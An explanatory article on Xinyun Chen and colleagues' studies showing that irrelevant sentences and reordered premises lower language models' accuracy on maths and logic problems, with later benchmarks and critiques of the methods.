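# Xinyun Chen's studies of how irrelevant information and premise order affect language model reasoning

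## The two studies and the question they ask

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Researchers usually measure how well these models reason by giving them mathematics or logic problems and counting the correct answers. In 2023 and 2024, the computer scientist Xinyun Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published two studies that also tested models on problems edited in ways that left the correct answers unchanged.

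In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made altered versions of school maths problems by inserting one irrelevant sentence into each. Of the problems a model had solved in their original form, it solved at most 18% in every altered version. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) rearranged the rules in logic problems and the sentences in maths problems, which could lower a model's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

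Chen received her doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022 and worked on both papers at Google DeepMind. Her Google Research profile lists her interests as program synthesis (having a machine write programs), neural-symbolic reasoning and adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs that make models fail). In autumn 2024 she led an online course on language model agents with the Berkeley professor Dawn Song, according to *LLM Agents MOOC* (2024).

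Chen and Freda Shi, then a student researcher at Google DeepMind, share the main credit equally for the 2023 study. Chen shares it equally with Ryan Chi of Stanford University for the 2024 study. Denny Zhou, who founded Google DeepMind's reasoning team, is the last author of both.

### Two problems and their altered versions

In one problem from the 2023 study, Claire will turn 20 in two years, and Jessica is six years older than Claire. The question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds a sentence from a template just before the question, stating that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. A reader can work out from this that the father was 12 then and is 32 now, but his age doesn't affect the answer, which is still 24. A distractor is a sentence, rule or number that the solver does not need.

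The 2024 paper explains its idea with three premises, a premise being a fact or rule from which the solver must derive the answer:

- If A then B.
- If B then C.
- A is true.

Suppose A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. C follows from these three premises in any of their six possible orders.

Both edits change the problem without changing its correct answer. In classical logic, the order of the premises does not affect which conclusions follow from them, and adding a premise never removes a conclusion that already followed. A reasoner who relies only on a problem's logical content should therefore give the same answer before and after either edit.

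Reordering a word problem takes more care than reordering premises in formal logic, because the order of sentences in a story often indicates the order of events. If someone spends half of their money and then loses ten dollars, swapping the two events changes how much is left. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded problems that could not be reordered without changing the answer, and checked the rewritten ones by hand. Shi and colleagues also checked by hand that their added sentences did not affect the solution.

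Let *s(p)* be the correct answer to problem *p*, and *M(p)* the answer that model *M* gives. An edit that turns *p* into *p′* preserves the answer when *s(p′) = s(p)*. The test looks at whether *M(p)* is correct and *M(p′)* is wrong. A single such case means little, since any solver sometimes makes mistakes. But if accuracy falls across hundreds of pairs, something that has no bearing on the correct answer is affecting the model's answers.

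In most test problems, as in school exams, the solution needs every piece of information given. A solver could therefore do well by always using every number it finds, or by carrying out the operations in the order in which the sentences come. Adding irrelevant information or reordering the premises can reveal these habits, which an ordinary test would miss. The lecture slides *LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, 2024) give an example of the error that using every number would produce. Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and Maria's monthly rent is $10. Asked for Lucy's balance, the model also subtracted Maria's rent and answered $66 instead of $76. When the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant context, the model answered $76.

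Lucy's case also shows that a wrong answer does not always mean the model lacks the necessary skills. The model could evidently do the arithmetic, and it could set the rent aside when given a hint, but it did not do so reliably without one. Conversely, a model that answers 24 to both versions of the Jessica problem may have passed for poor reasons, such as having seen the original problem in training. Stability under changes that preserve the correct answer is necessary for good reasoning but not sufficient.

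### How people do under the same changes

Neither edit would affect an ideal reasoner, but both papers note that people are not ideal reasoners. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies, published between 1979 and 2002, in which irrelevant information lowered the problem-solving accuracy of some children and even some adults. Zhou's slides highlight a 2002 study by Marzocchi and colleagues, who attributed part of inattentive children's trouble with arithmetic problems to an inability to inhibit irrelevant information. The 2023 experiment tests whether language models share this weakness.

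The models compare less favorably with people on premise order. How much the order affects people depends on the kind of inference. Given the rule "if it rained, the street is wet", a person told that it rained can conclude that the street is wet, which is *modus ponens*. A person told that the street is not wet can conclude that it did not rain, which is *modus tollens* and noticeably harder. Work by Girotto and colleagues (1997) and Dekeyser and colleagues (2000) indicates that premise order affects people on modus tollens problems but hardly at all on modus ponens problems. Chen and colleagues used only modus ponens in their logic test, and changing the order still hurt the models' performance.

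The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the human experiments used short problems with a rule and a fact. The problems in the 2024 study require between 4 and 12 rules, made of nonsense words such as "dax" and "wope", and the effect on the models grew with the number of rules. Somebody given twelve such rules in random order would probably take longer, and might well make mistakes without pencil and paper. Chen and colleagues note that a scrambled order makes the task harder because the solver has to go back and search for the next premise at every step. The human experiments support the claim that people cope well with reordered *modus ponens* when there is little to keep track of, but they do not establish how people would do on the longest problems the models were given.

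### Solving a problem step by step

The maths problems in both studies come from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school maths word problems that researchers at OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem has a worked solution in ordinary language and a final number. In one problem, which Zhou reproduces, Ali's class holds 120 students, and John has two classes that each hold an eighth as many. The solution finds 15 students in each of John's classes, then 30 in both, then 150 for the two schools together. The mathematics is easy, but a solver has to pick out the right quantities and combine them in the right sequence. A distractor or an unexpected order would interfere with those steps.

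Early language models did badly on such problems when they had to answer at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, attributes the large improvement that followed to chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Zhou's slides demonstrate it on the toy task of joining the last letters of the words in a name. The model failed on "Barack Obama" when it was shown only that "Elon Musk" gives "nk" and "Bill Gates" gives "ls". When the same examples included the steps (the last letter of "Elon" is "n", and so on), it wrote out the steps for the new name and answered "ka", and even a single worked example was enough. A variant replaces the worked examples with an instruction to think step by step.

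Zhou summarises a theoretical explanation of why writing out intermediate steps helps, drawn from work with Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and Tengyu Ma. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform one after another before producing its next piece of text. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from it, so a long calculation doesn't have to fit into one pass. But mistakes can carry forward in the same way. If the model writes a needless subtraction into step two, step three starts from the wrong number.

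Self-consistency is a way of limiting that damage. The experimenter samples several solutions to the same problem and takes the most common final answer. Zhou illustrates it with a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Of three sampled solutions, two end in $18 and one, through an arithmetic slip, in $26, so the vote goes to $18. The two correct solutions take different routes, which does not matter, because only the final answers count. In symbols, the method looks for the answer *a* with the largest total

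Σ*ᵣ* P(*r*, *a* | *p*),

where *p* is the problem and the sum runs over all chains of steps *r* that could lead to *a*. Sampling and voting approximate that sum. Greedy decoding, by contrast, takes the likeliest continuation at each point and yields a single solution, whose answer need not be the likeliest answer overall. Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout their 2024 experiments.

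"Reasoning" here means the intermediate steps that a model produces between the input and the output. This definition comes from Princeton NLP's *Reasoning with LLMs* (2026), a university lecture that credits its slides to Chen and Zhou. By this definition, a model that reasons badly is still reasoning, and neither experiment depends on whether the model "really" reasons.

### The findings as limits, and the models since

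Zhou's lecture from April 2024, two months after the premise-order paper appeared, presents both findings as limitations. Zhou begins by asking what machine learning lacks and answers that it lacks reasoning, which lets people learn from a few examples. Chain-of-thought and self-consistency are among the key ideas Zhou credits with bringing language models closer to this ability. The lecture also lists three remaining weaknesses: irrelevant context easily disturbs the models, the order of premises matters, and the models cannot yet correct their own reasoning.

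The point about self-correction comes from another paper that Chen co-wrote, and it makes the other two weaknesses more serious. When the researchers had models review their answers without any outside sign of whether those answers were right, the results got worse. This suggests that a model can't be relied on to spot the stray $10 on a second reading. Chen came back to this finding in a Berkeley lecture in January 2025. *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a set of notes on that lecture, also records the remark that the best models still make mistakes, sometimes obvious ones, and that people too tend to make trivial mistakes at first thought.

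By then the models had changed. According to the notes, the rapid progress of reasoning models began in September 2024. Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In 2022, users had to prompt models to work step by step. In *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Olev describes how developers came to train models to do this from 2024 to 2026. The training relies largely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

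None of the models in the two studies is of this kind. Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, Codex and an early version of GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and Google's PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All of them are long superseded, and their scores are not direct evidence about 2026 models. The field has clearly moved far since then. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

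Still, a model's peak ability is different from its stability. A proof of that kind shows what a model can reach with guidance, many attempts and a program that rejects every faulty step. The 2023 and 2024 experiments measured whether a model that can solve an easy problem still solves it after the wording changes, and only similar tests on newer models can show how that has changed. Chen has kept working on such tests. In 2025 she, Kaixuan Huang, Mengdi Wang and others published MATH-Perturb, a benchmark of altered competition problems. Its hard edits go beyond changes that preserve the answer. They alter the wording slightly so that the original method of solution fails, and a model has to notice that the problem is now a different one.

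## Experiments that add irrelevant information to a problem

Shi and colleagues named their altered problems GSM-IC, for Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context. They took 1,000 problems at random from GSM8K and picked 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these need two reasoning steps, and the rest need three to seven.

They made the added sentences by filling templates with a name and a number. In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She has 5 tickets, so she must buy 8 more. A distractor adds that Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. The added sentences varied in three ways:

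- The topic was either close to that of the problem, like the ride to the bus station, or unrelated, like somebody's shoe size.
- The name either echoed a character in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or did not ("Mary").
- The number was either within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range.

The combinations came to 58,052 problems. To limit costs, the researchers tested the models on a random 4,000 of them, an average of 40 versions per original problem. They used code-davinci-002 for Codex and text-davinci-003 for GPT-3.5.

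### Scores with one distractor

Micro accuracy is the share of all test problems that the model answers correctly. Macro accuracy is the share of original problems for which it answers every altered version correctly. Let *P* be the set of altered problems, *B* the set of original problems, and *P(b)* the versions made from original problem *b*. Then

micro accuracy = (number of *p* in *P* with *M(p) = s(p)*) / |*P*|

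macro accuracy = (number of *b* in *B* with *M(p) = s(p)* for every *p* in *P(b)*) / |*B*|

Normalized accuracy is micro or macro accuracy divided by the model's accuracy on the original problems. With chain-of-thought, Codex solved 95.0% of the originals and 72.4% of the altered problems, so its normalized micro accuracy was 72.4 / 95.0, or 76.2%. Its macro accuracy was 6.0%, because it answered at least one altered version incorrectly for 94 of the 100 problems. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell less, from 80.0% on the originals to 68.4% on the altered problems.

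In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The irrelevant information added to the problem is that Maria's neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months.

- With chain-of-thought, Codex multiplied $8 by 12 months and answered $96. It never used the number 10, but it lost track of the two months.
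- With least-to-most prompting, in which the model first breaks the problem into smaller questions, it took 10 months as the interval for soap and ended at $960.
- When it had to write a short program, it computed 2 × 12 bars a year and got $192.

Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were on the same topic as the problem. Codex with chain-of-thought prompting solved 63.1% of problems with an on-topic distractor and 80.7% with an off-topic one. Accuracy was about 8 points lower when names in the added sentence overlapped with those in the problem than when they were new, and about 4 points lower when its numbers were similar in size to the problem's than when they were very different.

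### What helped

The researchers tried several ways to keep irrelevant information from distracting Codex. They instructed the model to ignore it. They also tried adding irrelevant information to the worked example at the start of the prompt, with a solution that ignored it. Another method was self-consistency, in which they sampled 20 solutions per problem and took the most common answer.

| Method | Micro accuracy | Normalized | Macro accuracy |
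|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 72.4 | 76.2 | 6.0 |
| with instruction | 77.8 | 81.8 | 15.0 |
| with distractor in the example | 76.8 | 80.8 | 14.0 |
| with self-consistency | 88.1 | 91.8 | 30.0 |
| Least-to-most | 77.5 | 82.4 | 18.0 |
| with instruction | 80.6 | 85.7 | 25.0 |
| with distractor in the example | 80.7 | 85.9 | 28.0 |
| with self-consistency | 93.4 | 94.3 | 45.0 |

Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several samples, helped most. With both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, at least one of Codex's 20 samples had the correct answer for 99.7% of the altered problems. Most of the remaining failures therefore occurred because a wrong answer was more common than the correct one.

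Increasing the number of worked examples in the prompt from one to four raised chain-of-thought accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But on altered problems of more than two steps, with the instruction in place, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.6%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt made the model overfit to its examples.

### How much of the fall the distractors caused

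The test included only problems that some method had already solved, which inflated the starting score. A chain-of-thought prompt solved 95% of these 100 original problems but only about 60% of GSM8K problems overall. It probably solved some of the 95 unreliably, so almost any edit, even a harmless one, would have caused a few failures. The number of such failures is unknown because the study had no comparison group of problems with harmless edits.

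However, the comparison between types of distractor still holds, because the related and unrelated sentences were added to the same 100 problems. The selection affected both equally, so the gap of 17.6 points must come from what the sentences were about. The selection effect could more plausibly explain part of the smaller fall, from 95.0% to 80.7%, seen with unrelated sentences.

A different problem with macro accuracy is that it falls as the number of versions grows. If a model gets each version right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 40 right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A macro accuracy of 6% is therefore not as bad as it sounds, and macro scores from tests with different numbers of versions are not comparable.

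Least-to-most prompting with self-consistency had a micro accuracy of 93.4%. If the errors had been independent, its macro accuracy would have been about 6.5%, but it was 45%. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in some of the problems, since on nearly half of them none of the added sentences led to a wrong answer.

### Several distractors at once

The best-known successor to GSM-IC is GSM-NoOp, from *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024). *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 65% when Mirzadeh and colleagues inserted an irrelevant clause, and that they took the drop as a sign of pattern matching.

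In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled how a distractor connects to the rest of the problem, which neither previous test did. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, generates problems from graphs in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A program picks a path through the graph as the solution, adds distractor nodes that may depend on the solution's quantities but never affect them, and then turns the graph into sentences.

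In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many meat markets there are. A distractor gives the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities. A solver can calculate that sum, but doesn't need it. (The answer is 1, because the benchmark counts only remainders after division by 5, to keep the numbers small. Four times four is 16, which leaves 1.)

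GSM-DC has three scores. Step accuracy requires every equation in a solution to be correct and to use quantities the model has already defined. Path accuracy requires every necessary dependency and no superfluous quantity, but allows arithmetic errors. The third score depends only on the final answer.

The researchers tested six models on 100 problems per condition. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1's step accuracy fell from 26% with one distractor to 2% with fifteen, and that of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19%. Final-answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high. Under the path score, a model that works out the seafood supermarkets, discards them and gives the right answer gets no credit, and every extra distractor is another chance to lose credit this way. The scores are therefore good evidence that models include distractors in their working, but much weaker evidence of how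 often distractors lead to wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues also propose that the error rate grows as a power of the number of distractors *m*, roughly *m*^δ. For Grok-3-Beta, they give δ as 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. The 0.49 does not fit the step scores, because Grok's step errors rose from 57% to 81% as distractors went from 1 to 15, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. The 0.49 may describe a different score, but the mismatch makes the formula hard to rely on.

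Their training results are more useful. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, varying the number of distractors. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 |
| Light | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 |
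| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 |

Training on heavily distracting problems more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. It helped much less on problems longer than any in training. On those, a search guided by a second model that scores partial solutions raised accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2%. Oddly, the models trained with light or medium distraction did worse than the one trained without distractors on both clean and longer problems. These results all come from one model with a billion parameters, so they show that such training can work but give little indication of how much a large model would gain.

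### The same weakness in newer models

Strong models no longer have much trouble with GSM-IC. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on its hardest type of problem. In these problems, the irrelevant sentence is on a related topic, uses overlapping names and contains a number of similar size. Accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

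Larger amounts of irrelevant text still lower accuracy. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to problems, from a single sentence up to twice the number in the original problem. One irrelevant sentence with numbers lowered o3's accuracy on GSM8K from 97.4% to 95.7%, a small drop in points, but one that raised the error rate from 2.6% to 4.3%. The maximum amount lowered accuracy to 93.9%. Across four commercial models, the maximum amount lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on GSM8K and by 5 to 10 on AIME25, a set of competition problems. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems. Accuracy fell far more for small open models. Google's Gemma 2 2B dropped from 63.5% to 12.0% on GSM8K.

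Sentences without numbers did much less harm, lowering o3's GSM8K score by less than a point even with the maximum amount added. Sun and colleagues conclude that models are especially sensitive to numbers. That is plausible, but the sentences with numbers also came from other GSM8K problems, whereas those without were general facts. A line from another maths problem looks more like part of the task. In one case, o3 correctly found that Scotland has 44 unmanned ruined castles, but also worked out the total of a payment plan and counted some paintball guns.

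*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drops in scores. It added distractors to eleven benchmarks, including tests outside mathematics such as document search and tool use. With distractors written to resemble the question, the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Its score on the mathematics benchmark AIME25 fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. Most of the average drop came from other benchmarks, such as a retail customer-service task with tools, where the score fell from 74.8 to 25.2.

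The headline drop of 80% is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is partly a result of how Lee and colleagues averaged its scores. They used the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down, and this model scored 0.8 on the retail task. With an ordinary average of the same eleven scores, the drop is about 45%, which is still large.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, tested smaller models on school maths problems in Bangla. Their distractors describe a related person's belongings, an irrelevant property of an object in the problem, or an event with no net effect, such as a cancelled purchase. Standard models lost up to 40.7 points. The two reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B and 8B, lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Reasoning training seems to help, but at these sizes it solves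 only part of the problem and takes much more computation. Facts about related people or things lowered scores the most, as in GSM-IC.

To counter irrelevant information, *†DAGGER* has the model write the problem as a graph that labels each quantity as relevant or as a distractor. A program then calculates the answer. With this method and some training, Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 69.4% over the original and altered problems, close to Qwen 3 8B's 71.4%, and used about a ninth as many tokens. In a version with less training, removing the labels lowered accuracy on one set of altered problems from 65.4% to 60.4%.

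Islam, Ameen and Hamid reported more reassuring results in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026). They gave sixteen open-weight models a four-step chain of if-then rules and added up to 128 irrelevant rules about other made-up items. Most models stayed stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and several made no mistakes even with 128.

But the right answer in this test is always "True", so a model that says "True" to everything gets a perfect score. The seven instruction-tuned models may have done this, since they usually said "True" even when Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain. Their stable scores are therefore very weak evidence that they can ignore irrelevant rules. The result for OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b is more convincing, because the model scored 100% with 128 distractors and also declined to answer "True" or "False" in 72.5% of the contradictory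 cases. However, the irrelevant rules shared no items with the chain, so they are more like the shoe sizes in GSM-IC than the neighbor's shampoo.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A reasoning model could use its extra steps to identify the relevant information or to try to use all of it. Distractors change how long models reason, though not always in the same direction. In the Bangla test, they increased Qwen 3 8B's token use from about 2,070 to 3,660 per problem on one of the two problem sets. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tests models including Qwen3.5-27B on olympiad problems surrounded by irrelevant context, and reports that this context can shorten reasoning. The results may differ because the olympiad problems are self-contained, while the Bangla distractors are inside the problem and the model has to sort them out.

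Gema and colleagues tested how longer reasoning affects accuracy. They asked trivial questions whose answer was always 2, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and put up to five distracting statements between the facts and the question. In one setup, they gave the models larger or smaller reasoning budgets. In the other, they had each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

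Claude Opus 4 scored almost perfectly without extended reasoning and fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning, in both setups. One problem involved counting a board game and a video game. The distractors included a 13% chance that the games were imported, a friend's guess that there were at most 38 games, and another guess that the number was even. Without extended reasoning, the model answered 2. With a large reasoning budget, it reached 2 several times, abandoned it each time because the percentages looked like clues, and finally answered 26, which is 13 times 2.

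DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell more steeply, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when the researchers compared attempts whose length varied naturally. That comparison can mislead because going wrong may itself make an attempt longer. Claude's decline under set budgets is better evidence that the additional reasoning itself did harm. The effect is not general, since OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly constant on the same questions, and accuracy fell by no more than about two points when the distractors were about philosophy or cognitive biases instead of mathematics.

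## Experiments that change the order of the premises

Reordering premises changes only their sequence, whereas an irrelevant sentence adds information that a model can misuse. To isolate the effect of order, Chen and colleagues wrote logic problems using invented words.

### The logic test

Each problem lists rules, then facts about a person named Alice, and then asks a question such as whether Alice is "wozz". Each rule has one to three conditions ("If fum, then wozz" has one). The solver starts from the facts and applies rules until it reaches the conclusion. The words are meaningless, so general knowledge doesn't help.

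Each proof needs between 4 and 12 rules, and there are 200 problems for each proof length. Every problem appears with 0, 5 and 10 distracting rules, and each of those versions appears in five orders. That makes 15 versions of 1,800 problems, or 27,000 in all. The conclusion is always true, but a model gets credit only for a fully valid proof. If it reaches the right conclusion using an invented rule or fact, the answer counts as wrong.

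In the forward order, the rules appear in the order in which the proof uses them, so a reader can carry out each step on reaching it. Chen and colleagues used Kendall tau to measure how far the other orders depart from this one. To calculate it, take every possible pair of rules and check whether the two come in the same sequence as in the forward order. If *C* pairs agree and *D* pairs disagree among *n* rules, then

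τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2),

which is the formula in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), a study of training on reordered premises. Suppose the proof uses rules 1, 2, 3, 4 and the problem lists them as 1, 3, 2, 4. There are six pairs. Five agree with the forward order and one (3 before 2) does not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The forward order has a tau of 1 and its exact reverse has −1. At 0, as many pairs disagree as agree.

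The table gives the percentage of valid proofs for problems with 12 needed rules and no distracting ones.

| Kendall tau | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forward) | 96.5 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 82.0 | 65.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| −0.5 | 84.5 | 59.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| −1 (reverse) | 84.0 | 57.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best with the forward order. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from forward, but GPT-4-turbo did worst at a tau of 0.5, the closest to forward of the other orders tested. Tau therefore isn't a general measure of how hard an order is. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reverse order allows backward chaining, in which the solver starts from the conclusion, looks for a rule that would produce it, and works back to the facts.

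Shuffling the rules barely affected accuracy on short proofs. With four rules, GPT-4-turbo scored 99.0% in the forward order and 98.8% on average in the three shuffled orders (tau of 0.5, 0 and −0.5). With 12 rules, it scored 96.5% and 80.8%. This gap is too large to come only from longer proofs having more steps to get wrong. If each step were as reliable in a 12-rule proof as in a four-rule one, accuracy on 12 rules would be the cube of accuracy on four. That would be 97.0% for the forward order, close to the actual score, and 96.4% for the shuffled orders, about 16 points too high. So each step seems to become less reliable as a shuffled list gets longer, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in finding the next rule.

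### How the proofs went wrong

The models tended to use the rules in the order in which the problem listed them. Suppose Alice is A, and the list has "If B then C" above "If A then B". A model that works down the list reaches "If B then C" before it has established that Alice is B. The models often just stated that Alice is B instead of looking further down for the rule that proves it. Such invented facts made 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's 12-rule proofs wrong in the forward order and 30.0% in the reverse order. For GPT-4-turbo, the share rose from 1.5% to 12.5%.

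On the reversed 12-rule problems, GPT-4-turbo never rejected the conclusion, and PaLM 2-L did so only 1% of the time. Nearly all their failures were bad proofs of a true statement, so marking only the final "yes" or "no" would probably have shown almost no harm from reversing the rules. Marking the proofs strictly is still reasonable, because a model that makes up whatever fact it needs could also "prove" something false, but the resulting scores are not rates of wrong answers. By contrast, at a tau of 0, GPT-3.5-turbo wrongly labeled the conclusion unprovable in 55.0% of problems.

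Chen and colleagues also report that distracting rules magnify the premise-order effect. These are the scores with 12 needed rules:

| Distracting rules | GPT-4-turbo, forward | GPT-4-turbo, shuffled | PaLM 2-L, forward | PaLM 2-L, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 57.5 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 18.2 |

As distracting rules were added, the gap between GPT-4-turbo's forward and shuffled scores widened from 15.7 to 23.3 percentage points, then narrowed to 17.5 because the forward score had fallen so far. The growing effect of shuffling is clearer as a share of the forward score. Between zero and ten distracting rules, the loss from shuffling grew from 16% to 30% for GPT-4-turbo and from 24% to 50% for PaLM 2-L.

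### Reordered word problems

To see whether order also matters in ordinary language, Chen and colleagues built R-GSM from GSM8K problems of at least five sentences. They left the last sentence in place and reordered the rest, making small edits for grammar. This produced 220 pairs of problems. Most have five sentences, and none has more than eight.

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, which is 50 bills. He loses 10 on the way home and spends half of the remaining 40, leaving 20. He then triples his money to 60 bills, or $1,200, and changes it all into 240 five-dollar bills.

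The reordered version mentions the 10 lost bills just before the question, though it still says he lost them while getting home. All four models solved the original and failed on this version. The solution printed in the paper follows the order of the sentences. It halves 50 bills to 25, triples the $500 to $1,500, changes that into 300 five-dollar bills, and only then subtracts 10 to get 290.

The last two columns of the next table are numbers of problems, worked out from the published percentages.

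| Model | Original (%) | Reordered (%) | Solved only in original order | Solved only when reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1 | 85.0 | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4 | 79.5 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5 | 69.1 | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 51.8 | 52 | 18 |

When the premises were reordered, GPT-4-turbo failed some problems it had previously solved but solved almost none it had previously failed. The weaker models also solved a fair number of problems they had failed before, perhaps because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the original wording is not always the easiest.

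Of the problems that GPT-4-turbo no longer solved after the reordering, 45% involved overlooking the order of events, as with Thomas. In another 15%, the model needed a quantity that the text had not yet given. The remaining errors were more varied. In one problem, a bumper car rink has 75 cars, of which 12 are red. There are 2 fewer green cars than red ones and 3 times as many blue cars as green ones, and the rest are yellow. The answer is 75 − 12 − 10 − 30 = 23 yellow cars. When the sentence about yellow cars came before the one about blue cars, GPT-4-turbo misread the blue-car sentence as a statement about yellow cars. It then dismissed that sentence as unclear, left out the blue cars and answered 53.

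### Two objections to R-GSM

R-GSM overstates the effect of a typical reordering. To help with the rewriting, Chen and colleagues ran a program that tried different orders until a model failed. If the failing order preserved the answer, they could use it for the new version. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the drops in accuracy come partly from orders chosen because they made a model fail. The logic test does not have this problem, since the researchers chose its orders by their tau values rather than by how the models performed.

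The other objection is that order carries meaning in ordinary language. Besides indicating the order of events, as Sharma, Barman and colleagues (2025) point out in *DIMSUM*, it can change what a pronoun refers to. Suppose John picked 3 apples, Sam picked 4, and then "he" picked 2 more. Most people take "he" to be Sam, who ends up with 6. If the first two statements are swapped, "he" becomes John, and Sam has 4.

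Chen and colleagues checked by hand that reordering didn't change the answers, but these checks don't show that the new versions are equally easy to read. The reordered Thomas problem mentions the lost bills right after the change into 5-dollar bills, so a reader would naturally assume at first that he lost 5-dollar bills. Only the words "while getting home" rule this out. Some people would probably answer 290 too, and the paper gives no human scores for comparison.

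The objection barely applies to the logic test. A rule such as "If fum, then wozz" describes no event and contains no pronoun, so its place in the list does not affect its meaning. The bumper car result is also hard to explain this way, because that problem describes no events. The logic test is therefore the better evidence that order affects reasoning. R-GSM suggests that the effect also occurs in everyday text, but it does not give a good estimate of the effect's size. A fairer set of reorderings would help, but Sharma and colleagues note that the 2024 team did not release all of R-GSM.

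### Reordering with newer models

Jiang and Zhai published the most detailed recent test in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026). Each problem describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the model must determine whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem also has an equivalent version, with some statements turned around ("Bob is behind Amy") and all of them in a new random order.

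They score the two versions as a pair. Average accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly, plus half the share in which it gets exactly one right, so it doesn't show how often the model gets only one version right. On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1's average accuracy was 73.1%, but it solved both versions of only 56.8% of the problems. It got exactly one version right in another 32.7%.

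Reshuffling the statements without turning any around changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 fell from 94.1% to 93.6%. Turning all the statements around as well lowered its accuracy to 82.9%, so the wording mattered much more than the order.

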